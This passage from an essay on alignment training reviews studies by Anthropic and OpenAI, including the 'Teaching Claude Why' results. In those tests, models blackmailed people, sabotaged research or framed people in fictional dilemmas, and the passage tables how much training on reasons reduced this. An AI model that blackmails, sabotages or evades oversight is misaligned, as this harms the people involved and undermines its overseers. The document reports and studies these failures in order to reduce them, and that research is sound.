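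In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's new Spec warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people didn't anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI wants its models to raise considerations a user may have overlooked, without treating a prediction of her decision as if she had already made it. If the expense assistant suspects that "purpose" should apply to flights too, it can propose this to the supervisor and leave the flights where they are until she answers.

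### Do reasons generalize better than cases?

Anthropic compared training on cases with training on reasons in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026). The study tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did one of these 22% of the time on average.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Then they generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about ethics and act openly. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every example, but it was more likely to explain its values. Training on the best of these data sets lowered the rate to about 3%.

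In the most efficient training data, the user faced a dilemma, not the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the assistant for advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with the right action and more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
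| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice worked because Claude had reviewed each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewritten it to fit. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. So advice about someone else's dilemma did little good unless the answers were thoughtful.

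This is good evidence that the right action alone teaches too little, but weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference. The rewritten answers may have been better in other ways, and the model could have picked up the general character of a more conscientious assistant. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), which studies how traits pass from one model to another trained on its responses, gives some reason to suspect this. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses got rid of blackmail in the trained model, but leaving those prompts out didn't. A model can evidently learn more from examples than the behavior they are meant to show.

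Kutasov and colleagues also report that training on similar dilemmas lowered the rate of harmful actions in the tests but didn't reduce misbehavior on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training was based on the newer methods. Likewise, after enough corrections about taxis, the expense assistant could file every taxi fare correctly and still misfile hotels.

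Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Neither targeted the situations in the tests, but together they lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents lasted through a later stage of reward-based training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than examples alone and that doing both seems to work best. Varied examples also helped. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises improved test results, even though the model never needed the tools.

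OpenAI had less success with documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI would change its later behavior. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after OpenAI trained the model to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so we can't tell which difference explains their different results. The OpenAI researchers describe their results as early and think other versions of the method may work better.

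Anthropic's own staff are also cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because training with reasons can generalize better than training with cases and still not generalize well enough. A blackmail rate of 19% is a large improvement on 65%, but it is still too high for an assistant with access to a company's email.

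These experiments trained models on millions of words, whereas the expense assistant gets one sentence and can ask what it means. They still suggest testing the assistant's understanding with a case unlike the ones that prompted the correction. If the supervisor wrote "file by purpose" after the assistant misfiled several taxi fares, she could ask where it would file a hotel room booked for a training course.
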